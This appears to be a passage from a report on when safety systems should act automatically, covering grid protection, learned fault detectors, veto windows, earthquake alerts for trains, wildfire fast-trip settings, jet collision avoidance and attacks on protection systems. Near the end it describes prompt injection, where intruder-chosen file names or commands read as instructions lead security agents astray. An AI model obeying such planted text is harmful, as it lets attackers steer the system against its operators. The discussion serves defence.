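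A relay set to disconnect customers at 59.5 hertz will still do so after the grid changes. The setting may no longer be suitable, because the frequency now falls to that level in about 4 seconds instead of 8, but an engineer can calculate that before the change. Relay owners also have a rule of thumb for when to review settings, since a 15% change in fault current can require a new study, but learned models have no universally accepted equivalent.

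Idaho National Laboratory reports that the accuracy of learned fault detection can vary considerably with the share of solar, wind and battery plants, the mix of sensors and the quality of the data. It expects many systems to use several specialised models, because a single general model tends to be less accurate. However, each specialised model may need retraining when the grid changes, and another program must first choose which model to use.

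Missing data cause a different kind of failure. A relay usually measures its own line through wires in the same substation, while a detector for the whole grid needs data from many sites. The detector in *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (2020) reports an event only if more than 90% of the PMUs individually indicate one. Suppose 12 of 100 PMUs stop reporting. If the software counts the missing ones as "no event", the detector can't raise an alert even if the other 88 all indicate an event. If the software leaves them out, 80 of the 88 are enough. The researchers tested how accuracy changed with longer gaps in the data, but a designer also has to decide what the equipment does during a gap.

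Relays can also trip because of bad input. If a distance relay loses its voltage signal while measuring a current of 500 amps, for example, it divides zero volts by 500 amps and gets zero ohms, which looks like a fault right next to the substation. Manufacturers have long known about this, and modern relays can block the trip if the voltage disappears without the surge of current that a real fault would cause.

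A threshold can also be wrong because engineers tuned it on the wrong mix of events. The dataset for the detector that needs 90% agreement had about 4,800 events and an equal number of normal two-second windows. The researchers held back a fifth of the data for testing, including about 960 normal windows. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have meant about one false alarm in that test. A real grid has 43,200 such windows a day, nearly all normal, so the same rate would produce about 43 false alerts a day. A relay engineer avoids this mistake by calculating settings from the line's physics instead of from a sample of past events, but can still use the wrong line data.

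Sites that run the same model also share its errors. Utilities sometimes buy the two sets of relays on an important line from different manufacturers so that one design flaw can't disable both. Two copies of the same model don't provide this protection, because they miss the same faults when given the same inputs.

Buying from two suppliers may not help much either if both trained their models on the same data. Idaho National Laboratory suggests that NERC could help curate standard datasets for training. That would probably improve the average model, since labelled events are scarce. But it would also give every model the same gaps, so they could all miss a rare event that isn't in the dataset. Keeping some utilities' data out of the shared set and using it only for tests would be an easy way to check for these gaps.

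### Advice and control in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all current uses of learned models on power grids are advisory. Idaho National Laboratory rates learned fault detection 7 out of 9 for technical readiness, because utilities have used it in pilots and in systems they built themselves, but few have bought it as a commercial product. Its main example is AWARE, a system at the utility Southern California Edison that combines machine learning with physical models to find small anomalies in electrical waveforms. AWARE is meant to predict equipment failures so crews can fix the equipment before it fails.

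In this passive arrangement, the utility doesn't have to change its existing protection settings, and a false alert leads to little more than an unnecessary trip by a repair crew. Passive use suits maintenance very well, but it suits short-window alerts badly because an operator has to review them. Suppose a model recognises a failing part in half a second and the operator takes 5 minutes to review the alert. The alert is then of almost no use if the failure is one minute away, but the delay hardly matters if the failure is a week away.

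Control rooms use or plan to use models in a similar way. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator, describes systems that give operators recommendations to help them decide faster at critical moments. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, lists ways PJM and its members could use AI, such as planning outages, forecasting and assessing transformers. Khan rules out autonomous operation of the grid and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". PJM already uses a tool called HyperQ to check paperwork from companies that want to connect power plants.

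Regulators may not know all the ways utilities use AI. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding possible equipment problems, none of which needs a decision within seconds.

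The US government is funding more ambitious work through the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects across many fields in the programme's first year. For the grid, the programme funds tools for operations, for studying new connections and for helping operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). One project is a scenario-planning tool, which again provides advice (ASU News, 2026, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*).

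The programme comes closest to direct control in nuclear power. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports on a partnership between Microsoft and the department that is using AI to automate reactor control. Whether this is a concern depends on which actions the AI can take and whether a conventional shutdown system can still override it.

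Researchers have also built learned controllers for grid emergencies. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) mentions one called HADREC, which uses deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions on a simulated grid, receives a score for each result and learns which actions score well. The score might rise when voltage stays stable and fall when customers are disconnected.

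A simulator can produce thousands of emergencies that the real grid has never had, which helps a controller prepare for rare events. But the controller learns how the simulated grid behaves, which may differ from the real one. Before the Iberian blackout, grid operators could not see most of the rooftop solar systems that later tripped, so a simulation built from their data would probably have left those trips out. A controller trained on it might have disconnected customers at the wrong moment and raised the voltage further, as the conventional load shedding did.

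Cassiadoro and colleagues also list what control-room staff require of a new tool, including accuracy, constant availability and a way to take manual control if it malfunctions. Manual control is a reasonable requirement for a tool that works over minutes, but it offers little protection when a controller acts within a second, because the action is over before anyone can intervene.

### What would justify letting a model act

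Engineers can get good evidence most easily by running the model on live data and recording what it would have done, without letting it control the equipment. They should fix the model and its threshold before the trial starts so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. They should also record when each decision was ready, because a correct decision that arrives after the harm is a miss, and count the hours when data were missing.

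Such a trial can't show how the grid would have responded to the action, which matters most in a cascade. Predictions of equipment failure are also hard to check, because once a crew replaces the part that the model flagged, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Examining the old part helps, but wear doesn't prove that failure was days away.

A year-long trial may not include any rare events, so engineers also need to test the model on those separately. They can replay recordings of old disturbances, simulate new ones, or leave one kind of event out of the training data and then test the model on it. A model that gives unfamiliar events low confidence scores is much safer than one that confidently gets them wrong.

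Engineers need enough cases to bound the error rate. If a model fails with probability q in each case and failures are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 cases | In 3,000 cases | In 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

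If a model handles 300 test cases without a failure, that is strong evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. But a model that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass the same test about three times in four. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

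To test for missed faults, the 30,000 cases must all be real faults. A utility with 500 faults a year would need 60 years to collect them. Protection systems across North America operated 19,370 times in 2024, so pooling all of their faults might provide enough in about a year and a half, but every site would have to run the same model and would therefore share its errors.

Retraining makes it even harder to build a track record for a learned model. A retrained model may behave differently on cases the previous version got right, so at least part of the earlier record no longer applies. If the grid changes enough to require retraining every two years, no single utility will collect 30,000 faults for one version.

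The rate of false trips is easier to bound because harmless conditions are so common. To show with 95% confidence that a model would cause fewer than one false trip per site per year, engineers need about three site-years without one. A hundred sites could provide that in 11 days, but the data would all come from one season and probably from similar weather. Three sites observed for a full year would provide the same number of site-years but better evidence, because they would cover every season.

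Requiring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from every model would be unfair when relays don't achieve it. The North American figures suggest that protection systems fail to trip about once in 570 demands. To show that it does at least as well, a model would need to catch about 1,700 real faults in a row, which is still a lot but not unreasonable.

The necessary evidence also depends on what the model controls. Suppose 20 of the 100 alerts in a trial are real. The true share of real alerts is above 13% with 95% confidence, which is enough for automatic action in the earlier example if nobody could respond in time. A trial of 100 alerts may be enough if the action is connecting a reactor that someone can disconnect a minute later. But when a false action could disconnect many generators at once, that rare error matters most, and 100 alerts provide almost no evidence about it.

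## Arrangements between full automation and human approval

Few learned models have a good enough record to justify letting them act alone, and a short window rarely leaves time for a person to approve each action. Designers can instead divide the decision between the computer and a person. On a ten-level scale of automation that Inagaki reproduces, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if a person approves it. At level 6, it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, so it acts even if nobody responds.

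### Approval and veto

When a person must approve an action first, the equipment proposes it and waits. With a veto window, the equipment announces the action and carries it out when a countdown ends, unless someone cancels.

Suppose 100 alerts sound and 30 are real. As before, a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a needless action (L = 10C), and an operator who is in time acts on 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. This operator is in time for half of the alerts.

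| Arrangement | Real threats not stopped | Needless actions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | 15.75 | 3.5 | 161C |
| Immediate automatic action | 0 | 70 | 70C |
| Veto window | 0.75 | 38.5 | 46C |

Approval and veto give the same result for every alert the operator reaches in time. For the others, the equipment does nothing under approval and acts under a veto window. The veto window is therefore better whenever acting is better than ignoring the alert, which is when p, the probability that the threat is real, exceeds C/(C + L), or 9% here. This threshold doesn't depend on how fast or careful the operator is.

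Comparing all the options gives these ranges:

| Probability that the threat is real | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Ignore the alert |
| 1% to 9% | Approval first |
| 9% to 64% | Veto window |
| Above 64% | Immediate automatic action |

None of these boundaries depends on how often the operator responds in time. When the only choice was between deferral and automatic action, the threshold rose from 9% to 64% as the operator became more likely to respond in time. A veto window removes the need to estimate that likelihood, which is hard to do.

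However, the countdown uses up part of the window. In this example, immediate action becomes the better choice if the delay makes the action too late for more than about 8% of real threats. A relay that has to clear a short circuit within 70 milliseconds has no time for a countdown.

Veto windows also work badly when many alerts arrive together. If one disturbance starts ten 60-second countdowns at once and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each alert, the operator can check only three, and the other seven actions go ahead unreviewed. The log may not show whether the operator agreed with those actions or never saw them.

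*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir et al., 2026) describes a digital assistant that uses both arrangements. In one mode, it recommends a task and waits for the controller to confirm. In another, it starts the task, notifies the controller and allows a veto. The designers limit it to non-critical support tasks, and the controller alone is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This limit makes sense because a wrong instruction to an aircraft could itself cause a collision, making C about as large as L.

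The assistant can change modes as traffic, workload and the controller's estimated readiness change. Veyrié and colleagues want the display to show clearly who is responsible for each task. This matters because a controller who believes the assistant needs approval, when it will act unless vetoed, will let an action through by doing nothing. Their paper covers the design and workshops with expert controllers, but does not measure whether the assistant improves performance.

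### A small step first

In a staged arrangement, the equipment immediately takes a small step that is easy to undo, and a person decides whether to take the larger one. BART's trains work this way. According to Streetsblog's *Is BART Ready for the Big One* (2016), an earthquake alert slows them about as gently as they slow for a station, because harder braking could throw and injure passengers. The train operator can still use the emergency brake.

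Gentle braking can remove much of a train's kinetic energy before the shaking arrives. Claims Journal (2012) gives the braking rate as about 2 miles per hour per second, enough to slow a train from 72 to 32 miles per hour in 20 seconds. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, this removes 80% of it. If the shaking arrives after only 10 seconds, the train has slowed to 52 miles per hour and lost 48% of its kinetic energy.

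A small step can also give the person more time. Suppose a power line carrying 100% of its rated current would settle at its temperature limit, 50°C above the surrounding air. Heating is proportional to the square of the current, so the line would settle at 84.5°C above the air at 130% and 60.5°C at 110%. It has been running at 80%, which is 32°C above the air, and it closes about 63% of the remaining gap to its new temperature every 15 minutes.

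If the current jumps to 130%, the line reaches its limit in about 6 minutes, which is shorter than nearly every industrial minimum for a human response. If equipment immediately brings the current down to 110%, the line takes about 15 minutes to reach its limit, which is long enough to satisfy the 10-minute rules.

This arrangement fails if the step is too small, or if it leads the operator to think the problem is under control. The line in the example will still overheat, only later. The display should therefore show both what the equipment has done and how much time is left.

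### Arming the response in advance

A person can also make the decision hours before the alert. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, does this with power lines that might start wildfires. Its meteorology and operations teams assess fire risk daily on more than 1,000 circuits, according to PG&E's *Installation of Powerline Safety Settings Essentially Complete in High Fire Risk Areas* (2022). When the risk is high, they switch on more sensitive protection settings, which cut the power within a tenth of a second if, for example, a branch falls on a line.

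These fast-trip settings remove the delay that lets a device nearer the fault clear it first, so more customers can lose power. The delay is worth having on a wet day, but on a dry, windy day the current that flows during it could start a fire.

The settings seem to prevent most of the fires they target. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, trained a model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019 to estimate each circuit's daily risk. They compared high-risk days before and after PG&E introduced the settings. On high-risk days, the settings reduced a circuit's chance of starting a fire through contact with vegetation by 82% (confidence interval 67% to 90%). Clearing all vegetation within twelve feet of the lines reduced it by 48% (confidence interval 3% to 73%).

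PG&E estimates in its *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) that the ignition rate on protected lines is 69% lower than before the settings were introduced. It reported a 65% reduction for 2024 and says the settings cover 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers.

| Source | Period | Compared with | Fewer ignitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 2021 pilot | Previous three-year average | 80% |
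| PG&E | 2024 | 2018–2020 average | 65% |
| PG&E | Through 2025 | Before the settings | 69% |
| Warner and colleagues | High-risk days through 2023 | Similar days before the settings | 82% |

Warner and colleagues' estimate is the most convincing because they compared days of similar risk, whereas a drop from one year to the next may only reflect a mild summer. But PG&E had turned the settings on in all its high-risk areas by 2022, so the study had no unprotected circuits for comparison in its last two years. Other improvements made in those years might explain some of the effect.

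Large fires are so rare that we can learn little from a single year. PG&E recorded one ignition of 10 acres or more in its high-risk districts in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024 and 4 in 2023. The settings were in full use in all three years. Warner and colleagues found that 4.5% of ignitions grew past 10 acres. At that rate, the 57 ignitions of 2025 would have produced two or three such fires on average.

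But the settings also cause more outages. Customers on circuits with the settings lost power for an average of 137 minutes per outage in 2025, which met PG&E's target of less than 165. PG&E is refining the settings to reduce false trips. It is also trimming trees and keeping animals off the equipment.

Most trips probably prevent no fire, because most faults don't start one. Suppose 1 trip in 50 prevents an ignition (a guess) and 4.5% of ignitions would pass 10 acres. Then about 1 trip in 1,100 prevents a fire of that size. If each trip cuts off 1,000 customers for 137 minutes, preventing one such fire means about 2.5 million customer-hours without power. Preventing a fire that would have destroyed a town justifies that much lost power, but preventing one that would have burned a field does not.

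PG&E also has a strong reason to avoid fires, having filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after $30 billion in wildfire liabilities, but its customers are the ones who lose power. Regulators therefore have to monitor how the outages affect customers. According to PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (EPSS) Outages Monthly Report* (2026), the utility must report the hospitals, schools, well-water users and medically vulnerable customers affected by every fast-trip outage, and describe its efforts to restore power within 60 minutes. Energy Safety (2024), the state's wildfire-safety regulator for utilities, approved PG&E's plan but told the utility to better evaluate how the settings affect safety.

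Even after counting the cost of outages, Warner and colleagues found that fast-trip settings were much more cost-effective at protecting buildings than burying power lines, which cost $4.3 million per mile in 2020. Their damage estimates leave out deaths and smoke, and therefore understate the benefit of preventing a fire by any method.

PG&E has also added a detector that senses arcs from broken lines, which ordinary relays can miss, and trips the line immediately. About 2,000 devices had it by the end of 2025, and PG&E estimates that it prevented 45 ignitions that year.

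Arming in advance fails when conditions change after the decision. If staff leave a circuit on normal settings in the morning and the wind rises at noon, the fast response isn't available. If rain falls on an armed circuit, customers risk needless outages until someone restores the normal settings. Staff may also leave a circuit armed for too long, because a fire on an unarmed line would be much harder to explain than another outage.

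### What agreement between sensors buys

Requiring several sensors to agree reduces false alarms without involving a person. As in the earlier relay example, if three independent sensors each raise a false alarm in 1% of checks, requiring at least two to agree cuts false actions to about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), roughly 34 times fewer than with one sensor. Now suppose each sensor's total rate stays at 1%, but some of its false alarms come from a fault that affects all three at once, such as a bad power supply.

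| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from the shared fault | False actions, as a share of checks | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 34 times |
| 1% | 0.04% | 26 times |
| 10% | 0.12% | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.51% | 2 times |
| All | 1% | None |

Even if the sensors share only a tenth of their false alarms, most of the gain is lost. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared fault causes nearly all the remaining false actions.

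False readings from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border triggered ShakeAlert's false warning of December 2025. USGS traced three of the readings to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the system's processing centres. The fourth came from a faulty seismometer, and the fifth from local noise picked up by a seismometer in a city. ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals did not prevent the warning.

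If each of the five stations independently gave a false reading in 1% of checks, all five would do so together once in 10 billion checks. If a communications failure also corrupted three stations at once in 0.1% of checks, all five would give false readings together about once in 10 million checks, or 1,000 times as often. (These rates are illustrative.) Software that gave the stations on each communication link one shared vote would have counted three votes in Nevada instead of five.

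Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reported that scientists quickly removed the alert, but people had already received it. Withdrawing an alert is like vetoing an automatic action after it has happened, which helps only if the equipment can undo the action.

Waiting for stations to agree also takes time. The Shinkansen's own warning system lets a single station stop trains because its operators consider the seconds saved more important than the extra accuracy.

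### Earthquake warnings that stop trains

An alert can take longer than the 8 seconds assumed in the earlier example. When a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck east of Carson City in December 2024, the system issued its first message after 16.3 seconds, according to ShakeAlert (2024). At 3.5 kilometres a second, strong shaking would have travelled 57 kilometres by then, so anyone closer than that got no warning.

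The first estimate of an earthquake's size may also be far too low. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* examines a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, that same month. The system's first estimate came after 15 seconds and put the magnitude at 5.6, which means less than a hundredth of the energy. A railway set to respond only to strong shaking might have had to wait for a later estimate.

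BART's director told Streetsblog that trains could get 60 to 90 seconds of warning, depending on distance. Those are probably not the warnings that matter most. If an alert takes 8 seconds, a 60-second warning means that the earthquake is about 240 kilometres away. Shinkansen engineers use a formula, based on past damage, for how far from the epicentre an earthquake might damage a railway:

log₁₀(distance in kilometres) = 0.51 × magnitude − 1.5

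This gives 36 kilometres for magnitude 6 and 117 kilometres for magnitude 7. An earthquake would need a magnitude of about 7.6 to cause damage at 240 kilometres. Most damaging earthquakes would be much closer and leave far less time.

People may get even less warning than the official times indicate. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) found many reports of late, missed or unexpectedly short warnings, and concluded that delivery delays are substantial and vary a lot. A railway that receives the data directly can avoid phone network delays, but not the delay in detecting the earthquake.

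#### False and missed alerts

ShakeAlert rarely detects earthquakes that did not happen. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that between October 2019 and September 2023 the system estimated 95 events at magnitude 4.5 or above, its threshold for public alerts. Of these, 94 were real earthquakes, though the system got some of their locations badly wrong. The threshold is set below the level at which damage is likely, to allow for underestimates.

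Misses are more common. For the same period, the Congressional Research Service counted 41 public alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or greater and 12 missed earthquakes of that size, a miss rate of 23%. Lux and colleagues list seven, but they count an earthquake as missed only if the system produced no solution or placed it more than 100 kilometres from its true location.

Earthquake alerts have needlessly stopped trains in Japan several times. In 2009, a contractor's unnecessary update made the warning system transmit excessive readings, and the false alarm suspended eight Tokyo subway lines for a few minutes before the morning rush hour (The Japan Times, 2009). In 2020, the system misplaced a magnitude 5.8 earthquake by about 450 kilometres and so overestimated its size, according to BloombergQuint's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge*. The alert halted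 trains in the capital, but the expected shaking never came.

#### Buying speed with false alarms

Engineers at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute measured how many extra false alarms a faster system produces. Early in an earthquake the ground has not yet moved very far, so the conventional formula underestimates the magnitude. Noda, Iwata and Korenaga (2024), in *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems*, adjusted the formula for the time since the first wave arrived. They tested both versions on 9,737 recordings, of which 1,217 came from places where the earthquake could have damaged a railway. (The last two rows are calculations from their counts.)

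| | Conventional formula | Faster formula |
|---|---|---|
| Needed warnings missed | 394 | 311 |
| Needed warnings issued within 1 second | 147 | 430 |
| All warnings issued | 1,314 | 1,970 |
| Needless warnings | 491 | 1,064 |
| Needless warnings, as a share of all warnings | 37% | 54% |

The faster formula gives 83 more needed warnings and 573 more needless ones, or about seven needless warnings for each extra needed one. Among warnings issued between 1 and 4 seconds after the first wave, it saves an average of 0.8 seconds. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared slows by only about 3 kilometres an hour in that time. So the benefit comes mostly from the warnings that the old formula missed or issued after 4 seconds.

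JR East already uses the faster formula. Noda and colleagues argue that the extra stops are acceptable because seismometers along the track quickly show how strong the shaking really was. If it was weak, the company can restore the power, and trains can run again within minutes.

BART's delays are similar. After a small earthquake, its trains return to normal speed in less than five minutes, but an earthquake in February 2026 led to track inspections and delays of up to 20 minutes, according to Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026).

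Because a needless slowdown does so little harm, BART can test the system every quarter on trains carrying passengers. A utility could not disconnect a city just to check that its equipment works. The automatic actions that do the least harm when triggered needlessly are therefore also the ones with the best evidence behind them.

Some fire stations on the US West Coast open their doors automatically when they receive an earthquake alert, because shaking can jam a door and trap the engines inside. If the alert is false, a firefighter only has to close the door again, so almost any real chance of strong shaking justifies opening it without asking anyone first.

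### Falling back to a simpler rule

A fixed rule can take over from a learned model when the model's input is unfamiliar, its data are incomplete or its confidence is low. For example, if several sensors stop reporting, an ordinary current limit might take over from a model that decides when to reduce the load on a power line. The response stays automatic, so this arrangement suits windows that are too short for a person to act.

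Suppose 5% of cases are unfamiliar. The model gets 1 in 1,000 familiar cases wrong but 1 in 5 unfamiliar ones, while the fixed rule gets 1 in 20 cases of either kind wrong.

| Arrangement | Mistakes in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule alone | 500 |
| Model alone | about 110 |
| Model that recognises half of the unfamiliar cases and falls back | about 72 |
| Model that recognises all of them and falls back | about 35 |

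The benefit depends on how well the model detects unfamiliar cases, and learned models often give high confidence scores to cases they get wrong. A separate check on the input is probably safer than relying on that score. For example, the check could test whether the frequency is changing faster than it ever did in the training data.

If a model's confidence hovers around the limit, control could pass back and forth between the model and the fixed rule several times a minute, and each might undo the other's actions. A designer can prevent this by keeping the fixed rule in control for a set time after each switch to it. The fixed rule also needs maintenance, because if it operates only a few times a year, nobody may notice that its setting no longer suits the grid.

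### Acting at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter jets leaves the decision with the pilot for as long as possible. It is meant to prevent crashes in which an unconscious, disoriented or distracted pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

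Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that predicts collisions with the ground by combining the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity, at the last instant that still prevents a crash. The pilot can override it. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* adds that the system prompts the pilot first, takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond, and then returns control.

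Suppose a jet is 1,000 metres above flat ground, flying at 200 metres a second in a 30-degree dive. It loses 100 metres of height every second and will crash in 10 seconds. Rolling upright takes 2 seconds and 200 metres, and the pull-up takes about another 140 metres. With a margin of 60 metres, the manoeuvre has to begin at 400 metres. The pilot therefore keeps the decision for 6 of the 10 seconds. (The numbers are illustrative.)

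Waiting also makes the alert more reliable. Pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. If the pilot is unconscious in 1 of every 1,000 dives, a system that acted at 1,000 metres would interrupt 999 conscious pilots for each one it saved. But if all except two of the conscious pilots have pulled up by 400 metres, a system that waits until then acts three times in 1,000 dives, and one of those saves a life. Waiting raises the probability that the threat is real from 0.1% to 33% because it gives conscious pilots time to pull up.

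Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, including a student who had passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. By the rule of thumb for zero failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 550 with 95% confidence, at least in conditions like those of the tests. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

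Acting at the last moment works here because the computer can calculate that moment, no harm occurs before it, and a late pull-up prevents the crash as well as an early one. A branch on a power line meets none of these conditions, since the arc can start a fire immediately. The Iberian blackout didn't meet them either, because nobody knew in advance when the voltage rise would become unstoppable.

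The overloaded line is a much better match. Engineers can calculate when it will reach its temperature limit, and an automatic scheme could relieve it a few seconds before then by disconnecting some customers. In the 6-minute example, the operator would have nearly 6 minutes to decide and might find a less disruptive solution.

The operator has to know the deadline, though, and the grid operators in the 2011 San Diego blackout did not know theirs. A countdown on their screens would have shown them how long they had.

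### When disconnection is not a safe state

Automatic action on an uncertain warning is easiest to accept when it costs little, is brief, can be reversed by people, and leaves the equipment in a known safe state. Not every action meets all of these conditions.

| Automatic action | What a needless action costs | Time to undo it | When it may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing a train | A short delay | Minutes | If the train stops in a tunnel |
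| Pulling up a jet | An interrupted manoeuvre | Seconds | If another aircraft is close above |
| Tripping a local power line | An outage | About two hours on average for PG&E's settings | For people who depend on medical equipment or electric well pumps |
| Disconnecting a power plant | Lost power and voltage support | Minutes to many hours | When the grid is already short of either |

A stopped train isn't safe everywhere, so designers may have to define the safe state separately for each location. BART's *October 16* (2025), an earthquake drill announcement, explains that trains hold in place after an earthquake unless they are in the Caldecott Tunnel or the Transbay Tube, which runs under San Francisco Bay.

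How long an action takes to undo depends largely on how quickly someone can find out whether it was necessary. After an unnecessary train stop, seismometers beside a Shinkansen track show within minutes that the shaking was weak. After a power line trips, however, a crew may have to inspect miles of it for a broken wire or a fallen branch before switching it back on. Sensors that narrow down the location of a fault would shorten these outages without making fast-trip settings less sensitive.

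Switching off the power is often the obvious safe choice for a single factory machine, but a grid has no equivalent because every disconnection affects everything still connected, as it did in Spain in 2025. Automatic steps that keep equipment connected, such as switching in a reactor or reducing a plant's output, are usually safer for a grid.

Hospitals have backup generators, but these take several seconds to start and occasionally fail. If each of 100 hospitals has a generator that starts 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 start after a regional disconnection is 37%. A load-shedding scheme can exempt the circuits that supply hospitals. People who use ventilators at home are much harder to protect, because their homes are on ordinary circuits all over the region.

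## Attackers who set off or suppress automatic action

The false alerts discussed so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause one on purpose. If equipment responds to alerts automatically, a false alert can be enough to shut it down. The attacker doesn't need to control a breaker or valve directly, because the protection system already controls it. An attacker can also suppress a real alert, so that equipment keeps running when it should stop.

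A defence against setting off automatic action can make suppressing it easier, and vice versa. The table shows how many sensors an attacker has to falsify in each case.

| Arrangement | To cause a needless trip | To prevent a needed trip |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1 | 2 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 2 | 2 |

### False readings, altered inputs and planted text

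Suppose an automatic scheme disconnects customers when a power line carries more than 120% of its rated current. If the line is at 80% and a false reading shows 130%, the scheme cuts off customers for no reason. If the line is really at 130% and a false reading shows 80%, the scheme does nothing. In the earlier example, a line at that load reached its temperature limit in about 6 minutes.

Learned models can be easier to mislead because many small changes add up. As an illustration, suppose a model raises an alert when a weighted total of 28 measurements exceeds 1.0. Each measurement has a weight of 0.1, and a harmless case has a total of 0.6. An attacker who changed only one measurement would have to move it by more than 4 standard deviations to cause an alert, and a simple range check would probably catch that. Moving all 28 by 0.15 standard deviations adds 0.42 and also causes an alert,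 though no single measurement looks odd. The attacker would still need access to the data and some knowledge of the model.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) cites earlier research in which small changes to the input made security models give wrong results with high confidence. The paper is particularly concerned with attackers who distort monitoring data so that an automated defence overreacts.

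Language-model agents are also vulnerable because they read text that an attacker may have written. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that investigate security alerts. The records they examine include file names and typed commands, and an intruder can choose both. If that text reads like an instruction, an agent may follow it instead of treating it as evidence, a problem known as prompt injection. The paper lists prompt injection among the system's limitations but does not measure how often it would succeed.

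Planted text can also be as simple as a label. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI warned that attackers may give their software labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan". Such a label is only the sender's claim, so neither a program nor a person should count it as evidence that the traffic is harmless.

### A safety system under attack in 2017

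In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, which *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places in Saudi Arabia. The plant relied on these Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, to shut it down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), Triton was designed to give the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

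The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of a programmer at a Russian research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally, which would have suppressed an automatic shutdown. Instead, bugs in the malware made several controllers detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically when it didn't need to. The indictment lists two such shutdowns.

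Investigators from the security company FireEye, quoted by Security Affairs, had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and stopped the plant inadvertently. Operations paused for more than a week, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The attack showed that intruders could move from a plant's ordinary computers to its safety controllers, and that tampering with those controllers could stop production when there was no physical hazard. It did not show that they could have caused an explosion, and SecurityWeek notes that a plant's mechanical safety systems limit the damage possible through the controllers. The intruders altered the controllers' software, so the attack is not evidence about false sensor readings or learned models.

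The plant lost more than a week of production because its controllers shut it down in response to the anomaly, but the shutdown also led investigators to the malware. If the controllers had not responded to the anomaly, the plant would have kept running while the attackers controlled its safety system. Shutting down was the better choice here, although the same behaviour means that anyone who can disturb a controller could stop the plant.

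The attackers later got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. Most of the earlier calculations assumed threats like lightning, which doesn't change based on what a relay did last time.

### How an attacker changes the calculation

The decision rule for automatic action uses p, the probability that an alert is real, and C, the harm done by acting needlessly. Both are averages over past events, and an attacker can change them.

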